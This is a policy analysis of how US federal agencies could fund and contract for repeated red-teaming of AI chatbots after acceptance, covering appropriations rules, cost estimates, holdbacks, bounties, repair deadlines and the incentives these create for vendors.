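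Congress has loosened the bona fide needs rule for severable services. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *32.703-3 Contracts crossing fiscal years*, an agency can use one year's money to buy up to twelve months of these services, starting in that fiscal year and ending in the next. GAO's *Severable Services Contracts* (2009) adds that the twelve-month limit applies only to annual money. An agency with a two-year appropriation can buy services for as long as that money is available, and the rule doesn't apply to money with no expiry date.

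The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress hasn't yet provided, and those who do can lose their jobs and may face fines or prison, according to GAO's *Antideficiency Act*. A contracting officer therefore won't sign an unconditional promise to pay for a test in year three. The act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies, so an agency that lets outsiders red-team for free should first get their written agreement never to ask for payment.

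### One option, two orders

Suppose the chatbot contract began on 1 October 2026 and includes options for two-week rounds of red-teaming at $80,000 each. On 28 September 2028 the agency has $80,000 left in its fiscal 2028 budget, and the contracting officer wants to order a round.

The order is lawful if, for example, the vendor replaced the model on 10 September and the testers start work on 29 September. The agency already needs to know whether the new model is safe, so the need belongs to fiscal 2028. Fiscal 2028 money can cover the whole $80,000 even if the testing round counts as severable, because the work begins before 1 October and ends within twelve months.

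The order is unlawful if nothing has changed and the officer uses the leftover money to buy the round planned for June 2029. If the round is severable, all of it falls in fiscal 2029. If it is nonseverable, the agency must still show that it needed the round in September 2028, which is hard when the purpose is to try attacks that nobody has invented yet. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.207 Exercise of options* also lets an officer exercise an option only after determining that money is available and the need already exists.

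An officer who wants to arrange the June round early could place a separate order using fiscal 2029 money. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *32.706-1 Clauses for contracting in advance of funds* requires such orders to include a clause that makes payment depend on the new money arriving. The leftover $80,000 would still lapse.

On 30 September 2005, the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, exercised an option for a year of computer support that began the next morning. GAO recounts that the board charged the $758,875 to the old fiscal year, and that the board's inspector general concluded this broke the rule because all the work fell in the new one. If the support had begun a day earlier, the twelve-month exception would apparently have covered it.

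A year later the board used money from the fiscal year that was ending to renew five database subscriptions that it needed on 1 October. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board* (2007) found this lawful because the board had to order before the subscriptions ran out. But the board also renewed subscriptions that didn't expire until 31 October, which was a violation.

### Paying across several years

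A civilian agency can also sign a multiyear contract for up to five years of services. It must set aside either the full cost, or the first year's cost plus the estimated cost of ending the contract early. It must also determine that the need is reasonably firm and that a longer contract will encourage competition or save money. The need for red-teaming can be reasonably firm, because an agency that expects to run a chatbot for three years knows it will need testing with new attacks each year, even though it can't know what those attacks will be.

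Suppose the agency wants $160,000 of red-teaming a year for three years and estimates termination costs at $40,000. Under a multiyear contract, it needs $200,000 in the first year. If a new manager cancels the testing after that, the agency may have to pay the firm up to $40,000, whereas declining an option costs nothing. The multiyear contract therefore protects the testing better, but it also ties the agency to a firm that may test poorly.

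An indefinite-quantity contract suits continued testing because vendors don't change models on a schedule. The agency guarantees the testing firm a minimum, perhaps $20,000, and orders rounds of testing as it needs them. According to GAO (2020), the agency records the minimum as an obligation when it signs the contract and pays for further orders with money from the year in which it places them. If a vendor changes its model in March 2029, the agency can order a round that month and pay for it with fiscal 2029 money.

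Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause *52.232-19 Availability of Funds for the Next Fiscal Year* (1984), if a one-year contract of this kind runs past 30 September, the government owes nothing for work after that date until money for the new fiscal year arrives. Firms may charge more for that uncertainty.

Holdbacks raise a different problem because the agency may be unable to reuse the money it withholds. The bona fide needs rule limits when an agency commits money, but the agency can normally keep paying earlier commitments for five years after the money expires. It can obligate the chatbot's full price this year and hold back $1 million until a test in the next fiscal year. But if the vendor fails the test, the agency generally can't use the expired $1 million to order new testing. Officials who enforce the contract lose the money, which is the same pressure GAO found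 in the Joint Strike Fighter programme. The agency can reduce that pressure by testing early enough to decide on the payment, and spend any forfeited money, before 30 September.

### What a year of testing costs

The estimate below covers two hypothetical systems. The small one is the benefits chatbot, which costs $3 million a year and changes models once. The large one is a $60 million platform on which several departments run agents with many tools. The estimate assumes that a red-team firm bills $250 an hour and a federal employee costs $240,000 a year. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word, so it also assumes a combined price of $10 per million tokens for the attacking model, the target and the grader.

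| Yearly item | Small system | Large system |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 2 rounds × 4 people × 80 hours: $160,000 | 6 rounds × 10 people × 160 hours: $2.4 million |
| Re-checking a fifth of that work | $32,000 | $480,000 |
| Automated attacks | 40,000 attempts × 20,000 tokens: $8,000 | 1.2 million attempts × 50,000 tokens: $600,000 |
| Test copy and vendor's help | $40,000 | $500,000 |
| Agency staff | A quarter of one person: $60,000 | Four people: $960,000 |
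| Total | $300,000 | About $4.9 million |

Testing would add 10% to the cost of the small system and about 8% to the cost of the large one. The inputs behind these percentages are guesses, and real quotations could differ a good deal. The Pentagon's first bug bounty offers a rough check. It cost $150,000, close to the small system's bill for human testers, but it took place in 2016 and covered ordinary websites.

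The small estimate depends mostly on labor rates. If firms charge $400 an hour, it rises to about $415,000. If each automated attempt uses ten times as many tokens, the small estimate rises to $372,000, but the large estimate more than doubles, to about $10.3 million. Agents can easily use that many tokens on a long task, so a department with a large platform should get a token estimate before it promises weekly automated attacks.

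### Who would cut the testing?

Someone in government can save money, or avoid bad news, by cutting the testing, whichever budget pays for it.

| Source of money | What it suits | Who is tempted to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| The programme's own budget | A first test, arranged quickly | The programme manager, who could buy a new feature instead |
| A separately priced line item | Tests of one agency's own system | Budget officials, who can see exactly what they would save |
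| A fee on government-wide contracts | Attacks that work on many agencies' systems | Vendors, heavy users, and GSA if agencies start buying elsewhere |
| A shared testing fund | The same | Each agency, which hopes the others will pay |
| A central evaluator's appropriation | Tests of the underlying models | Congress, or a White House that dislikes the findings |

The programme's budget is the weakest of these sources for tests that must be repeated. Its manager may also be able to blame Congress for a delay, because agencies generally can't start new activities on stopgap funding. The government entered December 2026 on stopgap funding that runs out on the 11th, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, so a programme that has never paid for red-teaming may have to wait.

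A line item for testing is safer in the base contract than as an option, because officials would have to change the contract to remove it. They can drop an option just by letting the deadline to exercise it pass. When the chatbot's vendor also supplies the testing, it may bid $1 for the line item, recover the cost through the licence and do as little testing as possible. The agency can prevent that by specifying the hours and skills it expects, or by buying the testing from another firm.

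A fee on AI purchases would cover only part of the cost of testing. GSA's schedule contracts already carry a small fee on sales. If GSA added a 0.5% fee on AI purchases to pay for red-teaming, it would collect $15,000 on the benefits chatbot, a twentieth of the cost of testing it. GSA would need $2 billion of AI sales to raise $10 million. The fee could pay for a central team that writes new attacks, but each agency would still have to find most of the money for tests of its own connections.

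Agencies that use the same model can save a lot by pooling their testing money. If 20 agencies each spend $300,000, the total is $6 million. If they share a $500,000 team to attack the model, and each spends $100,000 testing its own databases and tools, the total is $2.5 million. But as with bounties, each agency has a reason to let the others pay, so contributions should be compulsory for agencies that use the model.

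GSA's USAi platform is a partial precedent for charging agencies. It used to be free but now costs a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). A shared testing fund would do better with a flat fee alone, because agencies that pay for each additional attack have a reason to run fewer of them.

The central evaluator, CAISI, was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the centre spent all of that on testing, it could pay for 33 tests of small systems or two of large ones. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under GSA's OneGov AI deals alone.

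Congress may raise the budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

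The centre has also stopped publishing its research. More money wouldn't fix this problem, and an agency can't use test results it never sees. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings the industry dislikes, though some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money.

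### Licences for a dollar or less

In 2025, prices were too low for a holdback to raise much money. A 10% holdback on a $1 licence is ten cents. GSA announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency, then Claude for a nominal $1. Google charged each agency $0.47, and GSA got xAI's Grok for $0.42.

Pay-per-use deals have replaced two of those offers. GSA's agreement with OpenAI now takes 50% off the price of tokens for 27 months from 1 October 2026, with no minimum spending. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic's new deal takes 40% off, also with no minimum. Google has kept its $0.47 price, but Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the offer ends on 28 February 2027.

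Payment by use gives an agency some leverage without any special clause. If the agency spends $50,000 a month on tokens and disconnects its chatbot after a failed test, the vendor loses $50,000 for every month it takes to repair the flaw. A holdback is also possible again, but it would be small. If the agency withholds 10% of six months' bills, $30,000 depends on the next test. In the earlier model of the vendor's effort, with *k* at $2 million, that raises the chance of passing by only 1.5 percentage points.

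The new pricing also puts the testing budget at risk. Wilkinson reports that the analyst firm Gartner said paying by use makes costs hard to predict, and that Forrester warned a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. An agency that pays for use and testing from the same budget may have nothing left for the June round of tests. Automated attacks also use tokens, so the agency pays the vendor each time it attacks the vendor's product. The agency could ask for free test traffic, which would cost the vendor little if the system is small.

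GSA has more leverage than any single agency because it controls access to many customers. Suppose federal sales bring a developer $10 million a year in profit, and ignoring a serious flaw raises its chance of losing those sales by five percentage points. Repairing the flaw is then worth $500,000 to the developer, far more than the $30,000 holdback.

The threat becomes less believable, though, as people come to depend on the tools. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that the government's leverage "will not survive renewal", because staff find it painful to move their work to another product. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, which quotes Tillipman, also cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation hadn't approved. If GSA withdrew a popular chatbot for security reasons, some staff might switch to something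 less secure.

GSA could more credibly stop new orders for a model until its developer repairs a serious flaw, while leaving existing users connected where the danger is low. It also has a good opportunity, before Google's offer expires in February, to ask for a working test interface, free test traffic and repair deadlines as conditions of the next deal. GSA has less to offer OpenAI in exchange for further concessions, because OpenAI has already accepted GSA's AI terms and its agreement runs until the end of 2028.

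### Finding people to do the work

Money won't help if the government can't find people who know how to attack AI systems. The evidence of a shortage is mostly indirect. Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, says its Tech Force recruitment programme has 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal, according to a FedScoop headline from November 2026. That figure covers engineers in general, and probably few of them have red-teamed a language model.

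The shortage looks more serious at CAISSI. The centre has lost staff, and a director hired in April lasted only days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. The House bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that one too. The Pentagon's operational test office had already lost about half its staff.

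Agencies can hire firms to carry out the attacks, so they don't need large red teams of their own. They do need someone who can tell a skilled firm from a weak one, read the records of successful attacks and argue with the vendor about repairs. The estimate above includes a quarter of one person's time for this on a small system. At that rate, 30 people could oversee the testing for 120 orders. Even a government short of engineers could probably find 30, but they would have to work across many agencies, because a small agency won't hire an expert it needs only a quarter of the time.

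## Which contract terms would pay for red-teaming after delivery?

An agency with only a quarter of one expert's time needs contract terms that mostly work without further negotiation. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its one-year chatbot contract with a $10 million purchase lasting three years, and accepts the chatbot at the end of month six. It funds the later years through options or a multiyear contract, and divides the money like this:

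| Part of the price | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Service: $1.5 million for setup, then $200,000 a month for 30 months | $7.5 million | The vendor |
| Ten rounds of independent testing, one per quarter | $1 million | A red-team firm |
| Bounties | $0.5 million | Outsiders who report flaws, and the company that runs the programme |
| Ten quarterly post-acceptance payments of $100,000 | $1 million | The vendor, if it earns them |

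The vendor can therefore earn at most $8.5 million. The sample wording below uses these figures, and the agency's lawyers would have to adapt it to the rest of the contract.

### Money for the testers and the vendor

A separately priced line item keeps the testing money out of the vendor's hands. The agency can award that line to a different company.

> Line item 3 covers ten rounds of red-teaming, each of at least 320 tester-hours. The Agency selects, instructs and pays the red-teaming firm. The Vendor shall cooperate with the firm and shall not direct its work.

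*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought 2025, memorandum M-25-22) gives quarterly and twice-yearly evaluations as examples of regular testing. At $250 an hour, each round costs $80,000. The remaining $20,000 a quarter pays for re-checking a fifth of the work and for about 20,000 automated attempts. This leaves nothing spare, so if firms charge $400 an hour, $1 million buys only six rounds and the agency has to choose which quarters to skip.

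A holdback gives the agency something to withhold if the vendor loses interest after acceptance.

> The Agency shall pay $900,000 of the setup price on acceptance and $200,000 at the end of each of months 12, 24 and 36. Each later payment is due only if no serious flaw is past its repair deadline on that date.

An agency ordinarily owes the whole price once it accepts the system, so the wording makes the later sums separate payments. The vendor could still neglect repairs for most of the year and rush them just before each date, so the holdback needs a more frequent payment alongside it.

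> For each quarter after acceptance, the Vendor earns $100,000 if the attack results stay within the limit in the schedule and the Vendor meets every repair deadline. If the results exceed the limit but the Vendor meets every repair deadline, it earns $50,000.

The half payment roughly covers the cost of one repair, so the vendor has a reason to fix a flaw but doesn't profit from having one. This arrangement fits Executive Order 14402, which, according to the Federal Register, also directed agency heads to try to move their ten largest contracts of other types towards fixed prices and performance incentives. A rule in the Federal Register (2003) let agencies add award fees and performance incentives to fixed-price commercial contracts if the fees and incentives depended only on factors other than cost. Attack results meet that condition, though a contracting officer should check that the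 rewritten FAR still allows this.

The limit is hard to set. Vought tells agencies to consider whether their measures can capture a system's baseline performance, but a new buyer has no baseline. The agency could base the first two payments only on cooperation and repairs, and use those rounds of testing to set the limit. But a vendor that knows this may do badly on purpose to get an easy limit, so the two sides should agree on a maximum before they sign.

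### Retests, access and repairs

> The Vendor shall give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its settings, tools or data sources. The Agency may test the new version during that time. If the new version fails, the Vendor shall keep or restore the old one. The Vendor may release urgent security repairs at once, and the Agency may test them afterwards.

This term requires retests when the system changes as well as on a set schedule, and the agency can pay for one by bringing the next quarterly round forward. Vought encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the previous version if they don't. Zava recommends running the same cases on both versions and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, response time and cost. The agency should also make this comparison, since a new model may resist attacks better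 but answer claimants worse. If the agency itself adds a tool, it should pay for the retest and suspend the attack limit until the test is finished. The term's weakness is that the vendor can't return to the old version once the model's developer has retired it.

The testers also need a safe place to work and a record of what the chatbot did.

> The Vendor shall run a test copy that has the same model, filters and tools as the live service but contains only invented records. The Vendor shall keep each earlier version available for testing for 12 months. The Vendor shall give the testers complete activity logs within one business day.

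M-25-22 requires vendors to give agencies the access and time needed for independent evaluation. As Zava describes it, GSA's AI clause also requires the vendor to provide a summary of the system's recorded steps, the sources it retrieved and which human reviewers had access, but only where the system performs and records those functions. Zava suggests asking for one such summary during the pilot to see what is missing. According to the clause, the summary does not faithfully explain the model's reasoning, so a tester may learn that the chatbot sent out a record but not why it did so.

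The same clause could lead to the loss of evidence, because it requires the vendor to permanently delete government data and custom developments, including specially trained model weights, when the contract ends, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. An agency in a dispute over an old flaw should tell the vendor in writing, before the contract ends, to keep this material. The test copy can also differ from the live service without anyone noticing, so testers should send a few harmless attacks through both and compare the results.

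Repair deadlines depend on how much damage a flaw could do. In the table, containing a flaw means stopping the harm, for example by disconnecting the chatbot from claimants' records. Flaws rated critical or high count as serious.

| Severity | Example | Contain within | Repair within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker can export many claimants' records | 4 hours | 10 days |
| High | An attacker can get one claimant's address | 1 day | 20 days |
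| Moderate | The chatbot gives advice that could cost a claimant money | 5 days | 60 days |
| Low | The chatbot writes a rude poem | No deadline | The next regular update |

> The deadline runs from when the tester sends the Vendor a working attack. The Vendor meets it when the tester confirms that neither the attack nor a set of unpublished variants works.

These deadlines are stricter than FedRAMP's 30 days for a high-risk flaw because anyone who can type may be able to exploit a public chatbot. The vendor will probably argue about severity, since moving a flaw from high to moderate gives it 40 more days. The red-team firm could propose the rating, and the agency could decide within a day. The deadline would keep running while the vendor objects. A repair also shouldn't count if it makes the chatbot fail more than an agreed share of legitimate requests.

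### Self-reports, bounties and renewal

> The Agency shall not reduce the Vendor's payments because of a flaw if the Vendor reports it with a working demonstration before anyone else does and repairs it on time. The Agency shall keep paying for up to five days of any suspension that follows such a report.

This protection removes the vendor's financial reason to keep quiet about flaws it finds. If the contract didn't require a working demonstration, a vendor could report that "long messages may cause problems" and claim immunity for a whole class of attacks. A vendor could also hold its reports until the red team arrives, so the contract should require each one within seven days of discovery.

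The vendor would also confirm every quarter that it had reported all the serious flaws it knew about. If that were false, the agency could recover the quarterly payments made since the vendor learned of the flaw and keep the rest of the holdback. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, vendors must report a material violation of GSA's clause within 72 hours. Some vendors may fear that reporting a flaw amounts to admitting a violation. The agency can promise not to cut their payments, but it can't waive the legal claims of people whose records leaked.

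> The Agency shall pay the first person to report a serious weakness, and shall pay again for an attack that defeats the repair. Employees of the Vendor and the red-team firm may not claim.

The bounty fund brings in people the red-team firm would not hire. If the company running the programme takes half of the $500,000, roughly as happened in Hack the Pentagon, the rest pays for 50 awards of $5,000. The fund may attract nobody, or so many bad reports that checking them uses up the money. The fund should start with invited testers, and the agency should be able to spend any surplus on extra red-team hours in the same fiscal year.

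> Before exercising an option, the contracting officer shall review the last four rounds of testing and the Vendor's repair record, and document how they affected the decision.

Renewal is often the largest reward the agency can offer. It also lets the agency improve older contracts, because M-25-22 has applied to renewals since autumn 2025. But an officer can read four bad reports and still renew because no replacement is ready. Vought asks agencies to set criteria for ending a system's use and to guard against dependence on one vendor, for example by requiring portable data. The agency could make its threat not to renew more credible by trying a competitor's chatbot six months before the contract ends.

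### Three vendors under the same contract

Suppose three vendors each win this contract from a different agency. Red-teamers find a new serious weakness in the third quarter after acceptance and another in the eighth. Routine security work costs $40,000 a quarter, and a proper repair costs $50,000. The calculation leaves out the ordinary cost of running the chatbot, which is the same for all three.

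The vendor that repairs quickly does the routine work and fixes both weaknesses on time. In month 16 its engineers find a third weakness, which the vendor reports and repairs. It earns $900,000 from eight full quarterly payments and two half payments, and receives the whole holdback.

The vendor that neglects repairs does no routine work. It earns the first two holdback payments, totaling $200,000, while the agency is measuring a baseline. It earns no more of the holdback because it then exceeds the limit in every round and misses its deadlines. The agency also suspends the chatbot for two months, which costs the vendor $400,000 in fees.

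The third vendor behaves like the first until month 16, when it covers up the new flaw with a $10,000 filter. If nobody finds the flaw, the vendor saves $40,000. If an outsider finds it in month 25, the vendor earns only half of that quarter's payment, loses $100,000 in fees during a two-week suspension and still has to make the repair. If company emails prove that the vendor knew about the flaw, it also repays $300,000 in quarterly payments and loses the other half of that quarter's payment, $50,000, and the last $200,000 of the holdback.

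| Vendor | Receives | Spends on security | Keeps | Would keep after a single acceptance payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs quickly | $8.40 million | $0.55 million | $7.85 million | $7.95 million |
| Neglects repairs | $6.90 million | $0.10 million | $6.80 million | $8.40 million |
| Hides a flaw that nobody finds | $8.40 million | $0.51 million | $7.89 million | $7.99 million |
| Hides a flaw that an outsider finds | $8.25 million | $0.56 million | $7.69 million | $7.94 million |
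| Hides a flaw, and the agency proves it | $7.70 million | $0.56 million | $7.14 million | $7.94 million |

The last column shows the result if the agency pays the full $8.5 million in month six and the vendor spends the same amount on security. The neglectful vendor keeps $450,000 more than the quick one in that case, but $1.05 million less under the proposed terms.

The terms also give a vendor that has found a flaw more reason to disclose it. After a single payment, hiding the flaw is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 80%, ignoring any business the vendor might lose elsewhere. The new terms lower that threshold to 20%, or to about 5% if the agency is sure to prove that the vendor knew. If each of the seven remaining rounds has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 52%.

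These results depend on officials enforcing the terms. The neglectful vendor would keep $8.3 million, more than the vendor that did the work, if officials were as generous as the Pentagon's award-fee boards and gave it 90% of its quarterly payments, released the holdback and never suspended the chatbot.

### Is $100,000 a quarter enough?

In the earlier model, the chance of passing is the reward divided by *k*, the cost of robustness. The vendor that repairs quickly spends $40,000 a quarter and passes eight rounds in ten, so its *k* is $125,000. A $100,000 reward is enough for this vendor, because it earns an average of $80,000 a quarter after paying for repairs, twice what the routine work costs.

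If *k* is $2 million, as in most of the earlier examples, the same payment produces only a 5% chance of passing. An even chance would require $1 million a quarter, more than the $600,000 the vendor receives in fees. The answer therefore depends on what kind of repair the chatbot needs.

A $100,000 payment is probably enough to change what a vendor does if better filters, narrower permissions and safer database connections can fix the weaknesses. An engineer who costs $250,000 a year costs $62,500 a quarter, so the payment would cover one engineer's work on the system for more than a quarter after acceptance. The payment is probably far too small to make a developer retrain a model. For weaknesses that only retraining would fix, the agency should rely on its power to suspend the service and on limiting what the chatbot can access.

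The agency can adjust the amount as it sees how the vendor performs. If the vendor passes every round easily, the agency may be paying for work the vendor would have done anyway, and some of the money would be better spent on harder tests. The agency could also switch to paying $200,000 every six months, which would double the amount at stake in each round but could let a flaw go unnoticed for twice as long.

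### Defence prototypes, subscriptions and resellers

An other transaction agreement for a defence prototype has to spell out all these terms, and M-25-22 doesn't apply, because it excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. The quarterly payments can become milestone payments, with milestones such as "the Vendor has completed round four and repaired every serious finding". They should start when soldiers first use the prototype, because the government may never formally accept it.

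The payments also have to be smaller, because ten payments of $100,000 would use up half of the roughly $2 million the Pentagon committed to OpenAI when it signed their 2025 agreement. Four payments of $50,000 might be enough if, under the agreement, test results also affected the much larger later orders. The Pentagon would need vetted testers instead of an open bounty. It should also let the commander decide whether to suspend a system, because disconnecting the spare-parts assistant during an operation could do more harm than the flaw.

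An agency has less room to negotiate special terms when it buys a commercial subscription. The subscription usually has no setup price to hold back, and the vendor is unlikely to keep old versions running for one customer. Under a pay-per-use deal with bills of $50,000 a month, a 10% bonus for good results would be only $15,000 a quarter. The agency would do better to drop the holdback and the quarterly payments and keep the testing line item, the notice of changes, the test accounts and the right to disconnect.

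M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, unless the agency uses them mainly for the AI. But Will reports that the final text of GSA's clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. An agency that buys such a tool through GSA can therefore have testing rights that the memorandum alone would not give it.

For a reseller, the payments should depend only on what it controls.

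> If only the model's developer can repair a flaw, the Vendor shall contain it by the same deadline and send the finding to the developer within one business day. If the developer has not repaired the flaw within 60 days, the Agency may require the Vendor to offer another model at the price in the schedule.

A reseller that meets these duties would keep its quarterly payment even if the underlying flaw remained. The weakness is that containing the flaw may leave the chatbot barely useful. Resellers shouldn't be surprised to be asked for proof that the developer allows the tests, because vendors already have to show compliance partly through statements from their subcontractors, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Zava also suggests asking to see the developer's own retirement notice alongside the reseller's migration dates, which would show whether the reseller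 had delayed passing the notice on.

### Will vendors refuse, or charge more?

Some vendors may refuse, but there are signs that many would accept. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) note in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI providers have tried to maintain sales by offering customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses whatever their size. Such a promise could cost a provider far more than a missed payment of $100,000. Burr & Forman called GSA's March draft the most comprehensive attempt yet to define the obligations of federal contractors that supply AI, and the final text kept the government's right to test. However, neither example shows that vendors would accept payments tied to test results.

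Vendors have a fair complaint about secret tests, because they can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen. BSA asked GSA to judge political bias with widely available methods, not "undisclosed, bespoke government standards", and the same argument applies to adversarial tests. The agency can publish the kinds of attack, the scoring rules and the limit, and keep only the prompts secret.

Prices will probably rise. Moreira Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula for what an uncertain return is worth to someone who dislikes risk:

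risk-adjusted value = expected value − *λ* × standard deviation

Here *λ* measures the vendor's dislike of risk, and the standard deviation measures how much the result varies. Suppose a vendor has an 80% chance of earning each $100,000 payment and otherwise earns nothing after paying for a repair. Ten such payments are worth $800,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $126,000 if the results are independent. With *λ* at 0.5, the vendor values them at about $737,000. It would want about $263,000 more to accept them in place of a certain $1 million, plus $400,000 for the routine work, for a total of about $663,000, or 8% of the $8.5 million.

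Most of the increase pays for security work that a single acceptance payment wouldn't have bought. The agency can limit the rest by splitting the payment into small amounts. If the whole $1 million depended on one test with the same odds, the vendor would value it at only $600,000. Splitting the payment helps less if one hard-to-fix weakness makes the vendor fail several rounds in a row.

### Will small firms drop out?

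Moreira Tomei and colleagues accept that demanding procurement standards can keep firms out of the market and reduce competition. PSC, an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its AI clause and warned of disproportionate compliance burdens (PSC, 2026). The proposed terms would add to those burdens. A small firm that borrowed at 10% to cover the $600,000 holdback would pay about $90,000 in interest before receiving the last instalment.

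The agency can reduce the burden on a small firm by paying directly for the testers and the test copy, and by holding back less of the firm's payment. It could add the difference to the quarterly payments, which arrive sooner. It could also phase in the attack limit over the first year. However, it should keep the four-hour deadline for containing a critical flaw, and deny access to the records to any firm that can't disconnect its chatbot from them in that time, because a leaked address does the same harm whatever the size of the company.

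### Will the findings leak?

The red team's report lists working attacks, so a criminal who obtained it would save weeks of effort. The agency should store the working prompts separately from the report and give them only to people who will repair the flaw or test the repair. Other officials need only a description and a severity rating.

The vendor shouldn't be able to demand complete secrecy. Under M-25-22, contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing internally how a vendor tests its product or what the tests found. GSA's clause gives the government's own information some protection. Will describes a new category of protected information, covering records that exist because the government used an AI system and that reveal how the government works. The agency could state in the contract that records of its tests belong to this category, so the vendor doesn't have to guess whether they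 do.

These rules lower the risk of a leak but don't remove it. Repairing flaws quickly helps more, because a stolen attack is of little use once the flaw is fixed. If a flaw can't be repaired, the agency should disconnect whatever the attack could reach before circulating the finding.

### Can one agency change a model sold to everyone?

The payments in the example are too small to make a major developer change its model, but much of the danger comes from the agency's own system. Limiting which records the chatbot can open protects claimants even if the model stays the same, and the agency's vendor can do that without the developer.

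Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that large buyers can shape whole industries, citing the US military, with its $916 billion budget, and companies such as Walmart and Apple that impose standards on their suppliers. A benefits agency has much less influence because it buys a tiny share of any developer's output. Their example of Zoom, the video-call company, is closer to the case of a shared AI model. When use of Zoom surged during the pandemic, its weak encryption came under scrutiny, and the company hired outside security firms and introduced end-to-end encryption across its service. But that pressure came from many customers and critics at once, not from a single contract.

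Agencies could create similar pressure by using the same terms. If 20 agencies each make $100,000 a quarter depend on how well the same model withstands attacks, a total of $2 million a quarter depends on the results, and one good repair can help the developer in all 20 tests. With *k* at $2 million, the combined payments would in theory justify the greatest possible effort. The real effect would be smaller because some failures would come from the agencies' own connections and resellers might keep part of the money. GSA could arrange this by putting the quarterly payment in its government-wide contracts.
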